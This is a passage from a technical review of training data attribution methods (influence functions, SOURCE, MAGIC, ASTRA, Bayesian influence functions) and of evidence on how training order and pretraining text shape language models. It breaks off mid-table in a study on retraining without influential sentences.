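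This weakens the three-epoch result as evidence for saving checkpoints. The formula implies a damping constant of about 0.036 for the short run, and a fairer comparison would use that value for the influence function. SOURCE with one segment comes close to that comparison. Bae and colleagues found that one segment could work well but several usually worked better, so the checkpoints probably do improve predictions.

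They also tested early stopping without the other complications of neural networks, using linear and logistic regression, which have a single minimum. When they stopped training after three epochs, SOURCE with one segment still had a higher LDS than influence functions, but the gap narrowed as training continued. When they solved for the exact minimum, influence functions had high scores, even for predicting the removal of a single example. Early stopping alone is therefore enough to make the usual influence function inaccurate.

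### Models trained on two datasets in sequence

The other difficult test used models trained in two stages on different data. For RotatedMNIST, a three-layer network trained for 20 epochs on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then for 10 epochs on digits rotated by 30 degrees. For PACS, a ResNet-50 trained for 30 epochs on cartoons, photographs and sketches, then for 10 epochs on art paintings. The queries came from the second stage's data, and the methods had to predict how removing examples from the first stage would change the final model.

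SOURCE again did well against the other methods. It treated the two stages as separate segments and scored only the examples from the first. Influence functions and TRAK cannot represent separate stages, so Bae and colleagues pooled the two datasets for them, which can greatly overstate the influence of first-stage examples. When they deleted the top-ranked examples and retrained, SOURCE's advantage was also larger in these harder settings than on the ordinary tasks.

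SOURCE had both the earlier checkpoints and a record of which examples belonged to which stage and how long each stage lasted. The influence functions had neither, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the checkpoints and the record. Someone with that record but only the final weights could estimate how much the second stage erased by measuring the second dataset's curvature at those weights. They would still lack the gradients and curvature from when the model learned the first-stage examples. Bae and colleagues did not test this intermediate method, so it is unclear how much of the gap the record alone would close.

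The tasks are also only a rough guide to language models. Digits rotated by 30 degrees fall between two of the angles in the first dataset, so the model learns almost the same skill in both stages. Pretraining and fine-tuning often differ much more, in both content and length.

### Predicting one fixed run

SOURCE replaces the details of a run with averages over each segment. MAGIC, by Ilyas and Engstrom, keeps them. It gives every training example a weight, normally 1, and calculates exactly how the query outcome *f* would respond to a small change in each weight. The prediction for deleting a set *S* of examples is then

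$$\hat f(S)-f=-\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

where *w_i* is the weight of example *i*. The derivative is the same quantity that unrolled differentiation calculates, but MAGIC includes the optimizer's running averages as part of the training state, so it also works for Adam.

The REPLAY algorithm calculates the derivative by working backwards through the run, as Hara and colleagues' method does, and adding up what each example contributed at every update. It recomputes states as needed instead of storing them all, so the number it holds grows only with log *T* for a run of *T* updates. The calculation takes about *T* + *T* log *T* training steps. In practice, one query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

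Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion weights. They fine-tuned Gemma on just under 300,000 instruction examples with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They kept the starting weights and the data order the same, deleted random sets of examples, and retrained.

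With 1% of the CIFAR-10 images deleted, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, while the existing methods tested, EK-FAC influence functions and TRAK, reached only about 0.25. On Gemma, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the other two did no better than chance. The comparison did not include SOURCE. MAGIC also predicted the size of the loss changes accurately, while EK-FAC and TRAK were off by at least an order of magnitude. MAGIC's LDS fell when more of the data was deleted, such as 20%, because a derivative describes only small changes.

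These scores are not comparable with those for SOURCE because Bae and colleagues mostly deleted half the data and averaged outcomes over many runs, while Ilyas and Engstrom deleted much less and repeated one run. Suppose that deleting a document raises the query loss by 3 for half of all data orders and lowers it by 1 for the other half. The average effect is an increase of 1, so a method that always predicts 1 is right about the average but wrong by 2 for every run. MAGIC would predict 3 or −1, depending on the run, which is right for that run but a poor estimate of the average.

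An influence function can't use the order of the training data to predict the result of repeating one run, which may partly explain its low score on this test. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that perfect predictions for individual runs would give perfect averages, but the reverse isn't true. Getting those averages would require training several models and running MAGIC on each.

MAGIC also requires the outcome to respond smoothly to the example weights, so that doubling a small change roughly doubles its effect. Many ordinary training runs don't meet this condition, and without it even an exact derivative is a poor predictor of what happens when an example is removed. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore adjusted the training procedures, for example by adding a small constant inside the square root in Adam's update to keep the derivative from growing too large. Another remedy is to train normally for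 a few hundred updates and treat the result as the starting point, but then MAGIC can't attribute anything to the data used in those updates.

A developer would have to make such changes before training, since the changes can't make a finished run smooth. They may be one reason MAGIC did so much better than AdamW-influence, even though both had a full training record. AdamW-influence also had the harder task of predicting the much smaller effect of dropping one example from one update.

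### Making exact attribution cheaper

For a single query on CIFAR-10, MAGIC took about 15 minutes on one A100 GPU, while EK-FAC and TRAK took 20 to 100 times as long. However, EK-FAC and TRAK can reuse most of their work across queries, whereas MAGIC has to go back through training for each one. MAGIC therefore becomes slower in total somewhere between 20 and 100 queries.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of replays by analysing several queries in each one. The calculation is linear, so a weighted sum of query gradients gives the same weighted sum of the queries' influence scores. If two queries depend on the training data in almost the same way, one replay can serve for both.

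With a budget of fewer replays than queries, their methods choose which combinations to measure and estimate each query's scores from the results. Each replay also needs a forward calculation through training, which shows how strongly each query's scores overlap with the measured combination. Chen and colleagues estimate that a query's LDS depends on how much of its influence pattern the measurements capture:

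$$\mathrm{LDS}_q\approx\frac{\lVert Y_q\Pi\rVert}{\lVert Y_q\rVert}$$

*Y_q* is the query's full list of influence scores, and Π projects it onto the patterns the replays have measured. The approximation assumes that MAGIC's predictions are correct, so the ratio measures how well the lower-compute method reproduces MAGIC.

One of the two methods, MAGE, minimises the total error in the influence scores, so queries with large scores count more. The other, SPELL, is designed to achieve a high average LDS and counts all queries equally. Chen and colleagues report that each method beat the available alternatives on its own objective in tests on a ResNet-9 and a language model with 92 million weights. Both methods still need a smooth training procedure and a record of the training run complete enough to replay it.

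### How much of the error comes from EK-FAC?

A low score for an EK-FAC influence function could mean that the final weights hold too little information, or that EK-FAC uses it poorly. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested the second possibility with a more accurate solver called ASTRA.

EK-FAC's simplifying assumptions leave an error that more computation can't remove, whereas iterative solvers such as LiSSA can approach the exact answer but are slow. ASTRA starts from the EK-FAC answer and corrects it repeatedly:

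$$u_{k+1}=u_k-\alpha\,(P+\tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\Big[(\tilde G_k+\lambda I)\,u_k-\nabla f\Big]$$

*u* is the current estimate of the damped inverse curvature times the query gradient ∇*f*. The term in square brackets measures how far *u* is from solving the equation, using the Gauss-Newton curvature *G̃_k* of a random batch. *P* is the EK-FAC curvature, which converts this error into a correction, and α sets its size. λ and λ̃ are damping constants.

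For a single direction with no damping, a true curvature of 2 and a query gradient of 1, the correct answer is 0.5. If EK-FAC overestimates the curvature as 4, it gives 0.25. With α = 1, ASTRA's next estimates are 0.375 and 0.4375, and they continue towards 0.5. EK-FAC only has to be roughly right for the corrections to work. In most of the experiments, ASTRA converged in fewer than 200 steps.

Everything in this calculation except the damping constant comes from the final weights and the training data. Wang and colleagues set that constant with the SOURCE formula, which uses the learning rates and the number of updates. They used the same value for EK-FAC and ASTRA influence functions, so the damping can't explain the difference between the two.

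The ASTRA experiments repeated most of the SOURCE tasks, including GPT-2 trained on WikiText-2 and a model trained for three epochs on FashionMNIST with noisy labels. ASTRA improved both influence functions and SOURCE in almost every setting. Influence functions with ASTRA had an LDS of around 0.5 on many tasks, often rising to 0.6 when averaged over several models.

The largest improvement was for the ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. With averaging over several models, the influence function's LDS rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA, without using any earlier checkpoint. ResNet-9 is a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at many positions in an image, and EK-FAC needs further assumptions to handle this. Wang and colleagues found that these assumptions can also hurt SOURCE, which may help explain why SOURCE did not score highest on CIFAR-10 in the earlier comparison.

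Averaging over models also helped more when used with the better solver, probably because averaging reduces errors that vary between models but not those that EK-FAC makes consistently. Wang and colleagues suggest that the main source of error is the solver in some tasks. In others, they suggest, it is an assumption of the method, such as that there is a unique minimum, and averaging can reduce the effects of that assumption.

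On MNIST and FashionMNIST, restricting the influence scores to directions above various levels of curvature lowered the LDS considerably, so the flatter directions contain much of the information about retraining. An ordinary iterative solver also converges most slowly in these directions. Stopping it after *J* steps of size α has almost the same effect as adding 1/(α*J*) to the damping constant, which suppresses the flat directions. Some of the poor results for LiSSA in other studies may therefore come from stopping too early.

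The PBRF is the response that a damped influence function measures. In earlier tests that deleted a single training example, it looked like a poor guide to retraining. ASTRA brings the scores closer to the PBRF, and they predict retraining better as a result. The two findings are compatible because the ASTRA outcomes are averages over many runs and large deletions. Scores from the final weights can carry a moderate amount of information about retraining even when they fail to predict one particular rerun.

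ASTRA shows that the original gap between EK-FAC influence functions and SOURCE is a poor measure of how much information the checkpoints contain. It doesn't settle whether checkpoints are worth using with a good solver. Wang and colleagues set out to improve the curvature calculation rather than to rank influence functions against SOURCE, and ASTRA can improve both methods.

### From small models to large ones

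The experiments with SOURCE, MAGIC and ASTRA all used small models or limited forms of training. Every language model in them was already pretrained, and the methods attributed behaviour only to the fine-tuning data. In the largest, Gemma-2B, only the added LoRA matrices were trained. The tests required hundreds or thousands of retrainings for each task, so repeating them on a large pretraining run would be impractical.

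Pretraining of large language models usually stops before the weights converge, and further stages of training follow. Both conditions favoured SOURCE over influence functions in the small experiments, so there is reason to expect influence functions to do worse on pretraining data than they did on nearly converged classifiers. Better damping could correct some of the error from early stopping, but it couldn't recover gradients from a stage that later training has largely overwritten.

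SOURCE may also lose accuracy at that scale. Bae and colleagues warn that gradients and curvature may change drastically while a large transformer is pretrained, and the small experiments don't show how many segments SOURCE would need to capture those changes.

MAGIC does not rely on this assumption, but it requires too much computation for most uses at this scale. Tracing a single query through pretraining would take three to five times as much computation as the pretraining itself. MAGIC is more plausible for a short fine-tuning run, where a developer can design the training procedure to be smooth and replay it for each query.

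ASTRA is easier to scale because it adds only a few hundred steps per query to an EK-FAC influence function. Each step uses a batch of examples, so for a large corpus most of the work would still be computing a gradient for every document ASTRA scores.

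## Does it matter when in training an example was seen?

A final-weights influence score uses an example's gradient at the end of training, so two copies of a document get the same score wherever they came in the data order. Their effects can still differ. In the toy model with three flats, suppose training stops after three updates and flat A is missing from one of them. By the unrolled calculation, leaving A out of the first update lowers the final weight by 0.04, while leaving it out of the third raises the final weight by 0.02, because by then the weight has passed the value that fits A.

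The weights may hold some record of when an example was seen, though an influence score doesn't extract it. *Fresh in memory* (2025) found that the activations of fine-tuned language models linearly encode when the models learned something, and that this signal survives long further training on shuffled data. The paper leaves open whether the same happens when a model trains from scratch.

"Timing matters" can mean that an example's influence changes from one checkpoint to the next, or that its total effect on the final model depends on when the model saw it. Most experiments on stages of learning support the first claim, but an auditor who wants to explain the finished model needs to know about the total effect.

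### Changing influence with a correct final ranking

Nothing prevents us from applying the influence formula at every checkpoint. For the three flats, it predicts that deleting each one would raise the query loss by these amounts:

| Weight at the checkpoint | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.67 | 13.33 | 40.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 3.33 | 8.00 |
| 2.25 | −0.08 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 2.63 | 0.10 | −0.23 | −0.25 |
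| 3 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 0 |

B helps the query early on, when any increase in the weight is an improvement, but hurts it once the weight passes 2.5, the value that fits the query flat. A's influence changes sign twice. The last row still ranks the flats correctly for retraining to convergence, because the weight ends at the same value whatever path it takes.

If training stops at 2.63, the scores at that point wrongly predict that deleting C would slightly lower the query loss, when deleting it actually raises the loss sharply. Whether a final-weights ranking is right therefore depends on how much of the effect of early training remains at the end, not just on whether influence changes during training.

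### The Bayesian influence function

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) propose stagewise attribution in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. The method tracks an example's influence through training and matches it to the periods when the model learned particular things. The classical influence function is undefined far from a minimum, and most checkpoints are far from one, so they use the Bayesian influence function (BIF). Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) adapted the BIF to single checkpoints in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*.

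The BIF replaces the checkpoint's weights θ_t with a probability distribution over nearby weights, which favours those with low training loss:

$$p(\theta)\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(z_i,\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_t\rVert^2\Big)$$

The constant γ controls how closely the distribution stays around the checkpoint. The influence of an example is the rate at which the average query measurement changes as the example gains weight in the loss, and this equals a negative covariance:

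$$\mathrm{BIF}(z_m,f)=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta),\,f(\theta)\big)$$

If weights that fit the example better also tend to fit the query better, the covariance is positive and the BIF is negative, so the example helps. To estimate the BIF, one starts at the checkpoint and takes many small gradient steps with added random noise and a pull back towards the start. One records the losses on the examples and queries after each step, then computes their covariances.

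In the toy model at *w* = 3, with γ set to zero, the BIF predicts that deleting A raises the average query loss by 0.72, while the influence function predicts 0.67. The difference comes from the curvature of the two losses, which a product of gradients does not include. For deleting C, the BIF predicts a rise of 0.22 instead of the influence function's zero, because without C the weight would vary more widely around 3.

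Kreer and colleagues show that the leading term of the BIF is a damped influence function. The practical differences from EK-FAC are larger:

| | BIF | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Covariance of losses over sampled weights | Gradients combined with approximate inverse curvature |
| Preparation | Choosing the sampler's settings | Fitting the curvature factors |
| Main scoring cost | Forward passes over all examples and queries for every sample | Gradients for examples and queries |
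| Layers covered | Any differentiable layer | Linear and convolutional layers |
| Main source of error | Poor sampling | Simplifying assumptions about curvature |

The BIF also gives the influence between every pair of individual tokens in one pass, which suits a study of how models learn the structure of text. On CIFAR-10, Kreer and colleagues found that it predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC, but took about five times as long. It did worse than EK-FAC on a fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights, and they blame the difficulty of sampling. Lee and colleagues' main language-model results use a model of the same size, so their scores may be less reliable than the image results suggest.

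The BIF is another final-weights method when it is computed at the final checkpoint, and it also gives duplicates the same score. Lee and colleagues point out that it can also be computed at an early checkpoint for a document the model hasn't seen yet, to measure how the model would respond to seeing that document. This score is more useful for choosing the next training data than for explaining past training, and *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) warns that the examples that influenced a model most are not necessarily the best ones to show it next.

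### Why influence might peak or change sign

Lee and colleagues derive their predictions from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of models in which many settings of the weights fit equally well. It treats learning as Bayesian, so that a distribution over weights shifts as examples arrive. After *n* examples, the distribution favours the region with the lowest value of

$$nL+\lambda\log n$$

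Here *L* is the lowest average loss in the region, and λ measures the complexity of the solution there. (This λ is unrelated to damping.) A simple solution can be favored at first despite its higher loss, but the complex one is eventually favored because *n* grows faster than log *n*. If the complex solution's loss is lower by 0.01 and its λ is higher by 5, the switch happens after about 4,200 examples.

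Around the changeover, the distribution covers both solutions. Suppose the old one has probability π. Moving to the new one lowers the average loss on a training example by *a* and on the query by *b*. The covariance between the two losses then includes an extra term:

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,a\,b$$

With *a* and *b* both equal to 2, the term is 1 when the solutions are equally likely and 0.36 when one has 90% of the probability. Influence can therefore peak during a transition, most sharply for the examples on which the two solutions disagree most. If the new solution lowers the loss on the query but raises it on the example, the term is negative and can switch the example's influence from helpful to harmful. The sign can also change permanently, because the way the two losses vary together may differ between the solutions.

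This is a prediction about Bayesian learning, and Lee and colleagues name its connection to ordinary gradient training as the main theoretical gap. The measurement also doesn't match the prediction well, because the sampler stays close to one checkpoint and may never visit both solutions.

### A network that learns categories in stages

Their clearest test uses a deep linear network, which has several layers but no nonlinearity between them. It learns the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. The network separates animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and finally the dog from the cat. The strength *g* with which it represents each distinction follows a known curve:

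$$g(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/g_0}$$

The distinction's strength in the data is *s*, its starting strength in the network is *g*₀, and τ sets the timescale. The curve stays near zero, rises quickly and levels off at *s*. Broad distinctions have a larger *s*, so their curves rise earlier.

Giving the dog more weight changes *s*, which changes both how soon the network learns a distinction and how strongly it finally represents it. The effect on *g* is largest partway up the curve. With *s* = 3, *g*₀ = 0.001 and τ = 1, a small increase in *s* changes *g* about 2.25 times as much halfway up as at the end.

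The dog helps the network learn about the sparrow while it is learning to separate animals from plants, since both are animals. Later, when the network is learning to separate mammals from birds, the dog makes the sparrow harder to learn. This change of sign appears in the BIF, in an analytical calculation, and in retraining without the dog, which compares the sparrow's loss at each point in training. Lee and colleagues show results for the sampler settings that agreed best with retraining, so the BIF's match with retraining is partly a product of tuning, but the analytical result doesn't depend on those settings. Damped classical influence functions computed at each checkpoint show a similar trend.

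All of this concerns the course of training. Each object has its own input, so a network trained to convergence without the dog can still fit the other seven objects exactly. The dog's effect on them therefore fades to zero as training converges, and an influence score of zero computed on the final weights would be correct.

Lee and colleagues also removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time, starting at different points in a 10,000-epoch run. Removing it hurt learning about the cat most around epoch 3,000 and helped most around epoch 6,000, in line with the BIF. The sparrow's most sensitive period came earlier than the cat's. However, they added up the loss differences during each window rather than at the end of training, so the test confirms that the dog's immediate effect changes but doesn't show whether the timing of its removal affects the final network.

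### Token types in Pythia

For a more realistic case, Lee and colleagues used public checkpoints of Pythia-14M and text from the Pile, an open pretraining corpus. They sorted tokens into six overlapping classes:

- left delimiters, such as opening brackets
- right delimiters
- formatting tokens, such as newlines
- parts of words before the end
- word endings
- induction tokens, which repeat a pair of tokens from earlier in the text, like the second B in "A B … A B"

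They then averaged the influence between tokens of each pair of classes, using correlations instead of raw covariances for stability.

Influence between induction tokens began to strengthen at about step 128, kept growing for roughly 30,000 steps and then declined. This timing fits earlier findings on when Pythia models develop the circuit that continues repeated patterns. Left and right delimiters helped each other very early in training but soon began to interfere as the model learned to tell them apart.

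The public checkpoints were too far apart to show the induction change in detail, so Lee and colleagues trained another Pythia-14M and saved it every 100 steps for 20,000 steps. On artificial sequences whose second half repeated the first, influence between repeated tokens rose sharply just after the relevant attention heads began to copy patterns, while influence between unrepeated tokens did not. This is good evidence that influence changes from checkpoint to checkpoint, at least between classes of tokens in a very small model.

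Lee and colleagues came closer to testing lasting effects by intervening at set times in training. They trained a transformer with 3 million parameters for 15,000 steps, and in separate runs quadrupled the weight of induction tokens in the loss for a single 500-step window. All runs shared the same starting parameters and data order. The extra weight delayed induction heads or prevented stable ones from forming when it was applied in the earliest windows. In the windows starting at steps 4,000 and 5,000, it made the heads form sooner, as early as step 5,000, compared with about step 7,000 in the control run.

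So the same kind of data had different later effects depending on when it got extra weight. But the experiment changed the weight of every induction token in 500 batches, and the outcome it measured was the strength of a circuit. Moving one document could have a far smaller effect on the final loss.

Lee and colleagues also point out a problem with methods that add up a document's contributions over the whole run. If the document helps in one period and harms in another, the two effects can cancel. The total may correctly predict what removing the document would do but hide its effect in each period. A developer who wants to know when a document mattered therefore needs separate scores for different parts of training.

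### Data value embedding

*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* estimates how an example's effect on the final model depends on which update used it. Its method, data value embedding, gives each use of an example a vector *e*, the shift in the final weights from leaving out that use, estimated by unrolling the later updates. The score of that use for any query is the dot product of *e* and the query's gradient at the final weights.

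The calculation works backwards from the last update, starting with a matrix *M* of zeros:

$$e_t(z)=\eta_t\,(I-M_t)\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta_t)$$

$$M_{t-1}=M_t+\sum_{z\in\mathcal{B}_t}e_t(z)\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta_t)^\top$$

Here η_t is the learning rate per example. *M* measures how much of each update later updates undo. With exact curvature, its values for the toy model's three updates would be 0.75, 0.5 and 0. The method approximates curvature with products of the training gradients, so a document loses the most influence when later documents have similar gradients. For example, an early text on quantum computing has less influence if many others on the subject follow it.

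This requires a gradient for each example when it is used in training. The method saves compressed gradients during training, with 1,024 numbers per layer, and ignores interactions between layers. For Pythia-410M trained on 1% of the Pile, the vectors took up 171 gigabytes. Computing them was about 16 times as fast as preparing LoGRA's influence scores, which need a new gradient for every example at the final weights.

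In that run, average influence on the final validation loss was very high for a short period at the start, then stayed low for a long stretch and rose gradually towards the end. GPT-2 showed the same three periods when trained from scratch on 1% of the Pile or on WikiText-103. According to the paper, early gradients are so large that some of their effect survives, later documents override similar ones from the middle of training, and documents near the end have few updates after them.

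The curve's shape depends partly on the paper's choice to divide each batch's score by the learning rate. That rate was low during the first 2,000 updates of warmup and fell again towards the end, so batches from those periods had less effect than their height on the curve suggests. The models were also trained with AdamW, while the formula assumes SGD, and Deng and colleagues found that this mismatch can badly distort scores. The late rise was absent when an already pretrained GPT-2 continued training on the Pile.

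The paper validated its scores on much smaller models. It trained networks on a tenth of the MNIST digits with SGD, removed 100 examples one at a time, and compared the scores with the measured effects. For a small convolutional network, the rank correlation was 0.82 for removal from the last epoch only and 0.68 for removal from all ten epochs. In similar tests on a fully connected network, influence functions had little or no correlation with the measured effects. But few updates follow an example in the last epoch, so the last-epoch result is weak evidence of how accurate the scores are for early pretraining documents.

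A larger experiment on data selection also suggests, indirectly, that the order of training examples affects the final model. While training Pythia-410M, researchers formed some batches from examples whose gradients resembled those of validation text. Doing this only in the first 2,000 updates and after update 20,000 gave 96% of the improvement from doing it throughout. The model still went through the whole dataset, so the strategies differed only in order. The experiment didn't check the scores of individual documents.

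### Position in a shuffled corpus

More direct evidence comes from Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*. They estimate how training on a batch changes a model's ability to predict that same batch. For a batch used at update *g*, the effect at a later checkpoint *c* is

$$\hat\tau_{g,c}=\big(\bar Y_c(g)-\bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big)-\big(\bar Y_c(\infty)-\bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big)$$

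Here *Ȳ(g)* is the average log-likelihood of the batch, and *Ȳ(∞)* is the average for text the model never trained on. If the batch's average rises by 5 between the two checkpoints and the unseen text's average rises by 4, the estimated effect of training on the batch is 1. This assumes that both would have risen equally without that training. Across the Pythia models, Lesci and colleagues found that the effect depends on the learning rate and on the batch's position in the data order. Their method averages over a batch, so it can't rank single documents, and it doesn't measure a document's effect on other queries.

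Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that finished Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights tend to give higher likelihood to text they saw later in training. In all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models, this correlation between likelihood and training order was still strong enough that chance would produce it less than about once in 100 million tries. A separately trained Pythia model showed almost no correlation with another Pythia model's data order, so the trend comes from the particular training run. The trend is clear across many examples but very noisy for any single example.

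Other results point to a weaker or more complicated effect. *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced those models, found that memorised sequences were spread through training roughly as if they occurred at random at a constant rate, and concluded that order has little impact on memorisation. Because the test only counted memorised sequences, it could miss a small general rise in likelihood. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on training dynamics, cites work in which models absorbed new text most readily 10% to 20% of the way through training. It also cites a separate study in which models gradually forgot earlier text unless they saw it again.

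Even if timing matters, one could defend final-weights scores by arguing that it is accidental. Developers usually shuffle the data within a stage, so a document could have appeared at any point in that stage. On this view, someone who wants to know what a model tends to learn from a document should average over those positions, and a score that varied with the shuffle would only add noise. The argument is partly persuasive, because the effect of order on a finished model is hard to detect for a single example. If differences in content matter much more than differences in position, a ranking that ignores position can still be mostly right.

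But the reply only argues that the average is the right target, and final weights give that average only under strict conditions. The average is also the wrong target for someone investigating one released model, because that model saw the document at specific points in its training.

The reply is even weaker when training happens in stages, because the developer then decides which documents come late, or when the model's behaviour affects what data it gets next. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that existing trajectory-based methods hold later data fixed when they remove an example. If removing an early example would also have changed the later data, neither a final-weights score nor an ordinary replay of the recorded batches captures the full effect of removing it.

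## What do studies of language-model pretraining show?

A limited search found no study that scores the same pretraining data for one language model both with EK-FAC at the final weights and with a method that uses earlier checkpoints or the full run. This report therefore has no rank correlations or overlaps of top examples for that comparison, which bears most directly on the question.

The missing comparison, between scores from checkpoints and uncompressed EK-FAC scores, would be simple to measure. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) compares compressed EK-FAC scores with uncompressed ones, and checkpoint scores could replace the compressed ones in its protocol. The paper uses 1,000 candidate training examples and 100 queries on OLMo 2, an open language model. It computes the rank correlation between the two lists of scores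 for each query, then averages the correlations. It also counts how many of the top 20 examples by uncompressed score are in the compressed top 20, with more credit for higher places (1 for first place, 0.23 for twentieth).

Existing studies of pretraining judge attribution scores by different standards:

- **Finding relevant text:** do the top-ranked examples contain the fact or construction in the query?
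- **Predicting retraining:** does the model change as the scores predict when it trains without those examples?
- **Matching trajectory scores:** do scores from the final weights agree with scores from the training run?

Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against the PBRF. Kreer and colleagues ran EK-FAC and the Bayesian influence function on Pythia models of increasing size, with 400 training sequences and 18 queries. Both methods used a single set of weights, and retraining would have taken too much compute, so Kreer and colleagues focused on running time and memory.

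### Finding text that carries the property

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence scores can find the text that taught a model something. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They studied grammatical constructions and facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For each one, one model was trained on the whole corpus, and another started from the same weights but was trained without the sentences that their filter had flagged as containing that construction or fact.

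They kept only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, because the full model's correct answers to those queries probably depended on the removed sentences. Then they counted how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences had the property.

Each grammatical query was a pair of sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the wrong one, which removes most of what the two sentences have in common. They tested four constructions:

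- reflexive pronouns, which must match the noun they refer to
- negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that need a negation or something similar nearby
- quantifiers after "there", where "few cars" is acceptable and "all cars" is not
- the position of question words, as in "Which girls ran?"

All three attribution methods used only the final weights and the corpus. GradSim compares gradients without accounting for curvature, so it amounts to TracIn with only the final checkpoint. TrackStar estimates curvature from products of compressed gradients. K-FAC is EK-FAC without the step that remeasures the curvature along each direction. The baseline was BM25, a standard search formula that scores texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

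Using K-FAC instead of EK-FAC probably made little difference. In a smaller test on the same constructions, 56.1% of the top ten sentences had the property with the EK-FAC correction and 55.9% without it. The study excluded SOURCE and MAGIC because they don't scale well to many queries, so it can't show whether trajectory-based scores would do better than the final-weights scores it tested.

These results are for the largest training sets. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the constructions and well under 1% on the facts.

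| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, property removed | Top ten with the property, best influence method | BM25 by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% | Higher (100%) |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% | Lower |
| Question words | 58.7% | 44.5% | Up to 51% | About equal |
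| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC did best on all four constructions, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was the weakest throughout. Accounting for curvature therefore helps find relevant text, as it helped predict the results of retraining in smaller models.

The hit rates are uneven, but a highly ranked sentence without the full construction isn't necessarily an error. When Sindlinger and colleagues examined these sentences, most contained part of the construction. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could still help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Their experiment shows that the removed sentences mattered as a group, but the remaining sentences may also have had an effect. They didn't test this by retraining without the top-ranked ones.

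An auditor would also face a harder task than this one, because subtracting the influence on a wrong answer requires a matched wrong answer, and an auditor usually has only the model's output. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone gave similar results for facts, question words and quantifiers after "there", but it was not enough for reflexive pronouns or negative polarity items.

### Facts are harder to trace

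Removing every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, and many that mentioned only one, lowered accuracy by just 3 or 4 percentage points. This is a small drop for what should be an easy case, since it seems obvious which documents support a fact. The Wikipedia model lost only 261 facts after filtering, and the Common Corpus model lost only 52. Some answers improved. For example, removing the sentences about Warsaw left the model with one fewer wrong capital to confuse with Prague.

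For the Wikipedia model, 19% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten mentioned both halves of the fact, while 66% mentioned only one. Of the same sentences, 22% had no finite verb (for example, "Buenos Aires, October 23."). Sindlinger and colleagues blame their normalisation, which divides out the size of each gradient and so gives more weight to a single name in a very short sentence.

These hit rates may also be higher than a search of the full corpus would give. Sindlinger and colleagues scored all of a fact's supporting sentences but only a fixed sample of five million others, a small part of the corpus. A full search would include many more unrelated sentences, which could push supporting ones out of the top ten.

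Earlier studies had similar trouble. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Chang and colleagues, who introduced TrackStar in 2025, found it worse than BM25 at retrieving text that states a fact. They also report that *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), which applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion weights, found supporting documents among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. Sindlinger and colleagues cite another study in which BM25 beat TracIn at tracing facts that a language model had learned in fine-tuning, so the problem may not be specific to final weights.

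These results may mean that the scores are wrong, or that the model learned the fact partly from text that doesn't state it. For example, a model that often reads about Paris will tend to answer "Paris" to questions about capitals. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite evidence that models can recall facts for which a search of the training data finds no matching sentence. Removing the influential documents and retraining can distinguish between the two explanations, but counting relevant documents can't.

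### Removing influential sentences and retraining

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, ran that experiment for grammar. They trained five language models with 67 million weights on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, and used EK-FAC to rank every sentence by how much it supported the model's preferences on each of 15 grammatical phenomena. They used hand-written filters to exclude sentences that contained the phenomenon itself from each ranking. They then deleted the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained from the same starting weights with the same data order.

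For comparison, they deleted 60,000 random sentences with similar lengths and word frequencies, or the 60,000 that BM25 ranked highest. These are some of the accuracies on test pairs that played no part in choosing the sentences, averaged over the five models:

| Phenomenon | Nothing deleted | Random deleted | BM25 deleted | Influential deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular and plural subjects | 92.6% | 93.1% | 93.0% | 89.9% |
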